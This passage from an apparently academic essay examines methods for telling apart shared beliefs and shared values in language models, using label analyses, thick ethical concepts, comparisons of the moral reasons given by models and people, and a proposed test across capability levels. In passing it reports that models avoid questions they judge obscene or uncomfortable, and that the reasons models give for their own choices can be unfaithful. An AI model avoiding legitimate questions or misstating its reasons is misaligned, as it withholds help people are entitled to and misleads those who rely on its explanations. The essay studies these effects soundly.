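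Labels can distort a weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model avoids questions that it thinks call for an unwelcome answer by 300 points on the researchers' scale and is indifferent to all others. The consensus puts 20 questions in this category, but the model would include only 10 of them. With consensus labels, the estimated effect is about −150, because the estimate averages the 10 questions the model avoids with 10 to which it is indifferent. Another model that agrees with the consensus on all 20 and avoids each by 150 points would get the same estimate, although its true weight is half as large.

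Some of the instability arises because the models gave 94% of questions the lowest label for obscenity. The estimated effect of explicit obscenity therefore depends on few questions, and relabelling one or two could change it a lot.

The two analyses differed most for explicit obscenity and highly uncomfortable truths. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their finding that models avoid such questions, because a model avoids a question it considers obscene even when other models disagree. We would expect this if each model applies its weights to its own beliefs. But a model's reluctance to answer a question could also affect how it labels the question, just as models' moral views affected their ratings of grammar.

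Wang and colleagues compare the effects estimated with each model's own labels to those estimated with consensus labels, but they don't test which labels make the models' effects more alike. Other researchers could test this, because Wang and colleagues have released each model's labels and the data on the models' choices. If the effects were more alike with the models' own labels, that would suggest that the models share weights but describe the questions differently.

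### Where facts end and values begin

Swapping beliefs and weights requires the researcher to separate them first, and labels such as "harmful" make this difficult. Suppose two models both expect one in a thousand people who follow some climbing advice to get hurt. One labels the risk of harm "low" and the other "high", because the second gives injuries more weight. If the researcher treats the labels as beliefs, the models appear to disagree about a fact. Asking for the probability of injury instead shows that they agree about the fact and disagree about how much it matters.

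Giving both models the consensus label treats a difference in how much they worry as a difference in knowledge, and removes it. The score with common beliefs will then overstate how far the models share values.

Philosophers call words such as "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" *thick* because they both evaluate a person and describe what he or she is like. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, contrasts them with thin words such as "good" and "wrong". On a reductive view, we can split a thick concept into its parts, so that "cruel" means something like "deliberately causes suffering" plus disapproval. A researcher could then treat the description as a belief and the disapproval as a weight.

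In his "disentangling" argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* covers, the philosopher John McDowell claims that someone who knew only a neutral description of cruelty, and didn't understand why people condemn it, could not tell which new cases count as cruel. For example, teasing a friend about his divorce or hiding a diagnosis from a dying man may or may not be cruel. People who understand the word decide by asking what is bad about cruelty, and there may be no list of neutral features that picks out the same cases. If so, two models can't agree on how cruel an action is while leaving their values aside.

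One reply is that a concept can have separate parts even if the descriptive part doesn't determine which cases the concept covers. "Cruel" might mean roughly "bad because of the suffering it inflicts". Which actions count as cruel then depends partly on values, but two models can still estimate the amount of suffering.

Another reply, which matters more for experiments, is that a separation can be useful without being absolute. Researchers only need some consequences that models with different values would measure in the same way, so they don't have to sort every concept into fact or value. Deaths, days in prison and euros of tax work well enough, even though people may disagree about how to count a death that air pollution brings forward by a month. I find this reply convincing for policies whose effects people routinely count, but less so for outcomes such as a loss of dignity, where nearly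 all the relevant concepts are thick.

Researchers can also check how much the line between beliefs and values matters by drawing it in two places. Suppose the evaluative agreement between two models is 0.80 when "harmful" is treated as a belief, and 0.75 when it is replaced with the probability of injury and each model weighs that probability itself. The placement of the line then makes little difference. If the second figure were 0.30, most of the apparent agreement would have come from classifying "harmful" as a belief.

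Wang and colleagues sorted their features into five groups, from least to most subjective, so the features could be used for such a check. Grammar is near the least subjective end, judgments about quality and intellectual appeal come later, and helpfulness, harm and uncomfortable truth come last. A researcher could start with the more descriptive features and add the others group by group. However, agreement between models doesn't reliably show which group a feature belongs in, because models can agree by sharing a standard as well as by detecting the same fact. Wang and colleagues class obscenity as an evaluative judgment, yet the models agreed on it as closely as on any other feature.

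### Reasons that models and people state

Researchers can also ask for reasons instead of estimating beliefs and weights from numbers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to seven models and to human annotators, with three annotators per question. For 300 of the questions, they also asked for the reason behind each verdict, chosen from a fixed list. For everyday wrongdoing, the list contained ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises, and annotators could choose several.

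The three most capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, gave the same verdict as the human majority on 88–89% of questions. The reasons matched less well. In the table, the figures for principles are the number of principles two annotators both chose, divided by the number at least one chose. The other figures are the share of questions on which two annotators gave the same reason.

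| Type of reason | Two people | Two of the three most capable models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Most of the shortfall on principles that Machidon and colleagues emphasise in the last column is ordinary variation between annotators, because two people also chose quite different principles. The kinds of reason that people and models favoured are better evidence of a real difference. In one question, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said that it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models said that it was morally wrong. Across all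 the questions about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often and models chose "morally wrong" most often.

The three most capable models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and their reasons overlapped more than people's did on every measure. This is some evidence that these models share moral priorities as well as conclusions, but it is limited because models may also learn similar ways of explaining themselves, and a short list of reasons makes overlap more likely.

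Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a method for longer arguments. They used language models to extract Lex Fridman podcast guests' reasoning about the risks of AI and to classify each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. They then paired optimists with pessimists and used the models to find where each pair's premises contradicted each other. A *root* disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any of the others.

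In the debate about whether AI threatens human survival, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts and only 7% about values. On AI companionship, evaluations made up a third of all disagreements, but this debate had too few arguments to show that values matter more there. The figures for values are less certain than the others because the guests left 43% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the language models had to infer these from the rest of the argument.

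These speakers are people who disagree, while the question here is why language models agree. A researcher could adapt the method by asking models to argue for their preferences, pairing models that reach the same conclusion, and counting the premises they contradict each other on. This would identify models that agree for opposite reasons, like the inhabitants in Mongin's bridge example. The fifth type, definitions, would also be useful, since disagreements over what counts as a real friendship are neither clearly factual nor clearly evaluative.

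Both studies acknowledge that the reasons people or models give for a judgment may not be the ones that produced it. Freedman and Toni found that models asked to name the most important attribute in their own choices often named the wrong one. A stated reason is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test. If a model gives a broken promise as its reason for judging an action wrong, a researcher can remove the promise from the story and see whether the verdict changes.

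### A test across capability levels

A full test of convergence would apply the swap to models of different capability. It could use about 25 models from at least five developers, with small and large ones from each. It should compare only models from different developers, because a company's models share much of their training. It should also rank the models by something other than MMLU and separately measure how accurately each one forecasts, to see whether similarity increases with knowledge or with something else.

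The items could be 300 real or proposed policies, including some that governments have recently adopted and whose effects nobody knows yet. For each policy, the researcher would list about ten countable consequences, such as deaths, jobs, household income and people detained. The test would then have five steps:

1. Ask each model to choose between pairs of policies described only by name, in both orders and several wordings, and fit utilities to its choices.
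2. Ask each model, in separate conversations, how much of each consequence it expects from each policy.
3. Ask each model to choose between invented policies with randomly drawn, stated consequences, and estimate its weights from these choices.
4. Combine each model's beliefs and weights to predict its choices in the first step.
5. If the predictions are good, swap the beliefs and then the weights between models and recalculate the similarities.

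The fourth step is a real test because the third estimates the weights from different choices than the ones being predicted. If a model weighs consequences differently when the question states them, as the medical decisions suggested, the predictions will fail, and the researcher will know not to trust the swap. The second step is expensive because asking 25 models about ten consequences of 300 policies, five times each, takes 375,000 questions.

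Suppose that, after correction for choice noise, similarity rises from 0.2 among small models to 0.4 among large ones. Under the simple conditions of the earlier formula, different causes would produce these results:

| Cause of the rise | Common beliefs, own weights | Common weights, own beliefs | Accuracy of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn more about the world | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.50 | Rises |
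| Models come to share the same mistakes | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.50 | Unchanged |
| Models' weights become more alike | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 | Unchanged |
| Weights become more alike and models learn more | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.50 | Rises |

Only the last two rows would support the claim that values converge. Real results would be less clear, because consequences are correlated and the scores depend on the reference. The researcher should therefore calculate the scores with several references and check whether the trend has the same direction in each.

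The uncertainty in these trends will be larger than it looks. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since one unusual model affects 24 of them. Koçak and colleagues had the same problem with pairs of arguments, so they repeatedly resampled the arguments instead of the pairs. Here, the researcher could resample models, or whole developers.

None of the studies discussed so far runs this whole test, and no other published study seems to. The data Wang and colleagues released would allow a small version with 20 models, using the models' own labels as beliefs and the estimated effects of features as weights. It would show whether more capable models share weights on the features of questions, but not whether they agree on what a carbon tax would do or how much that matters.
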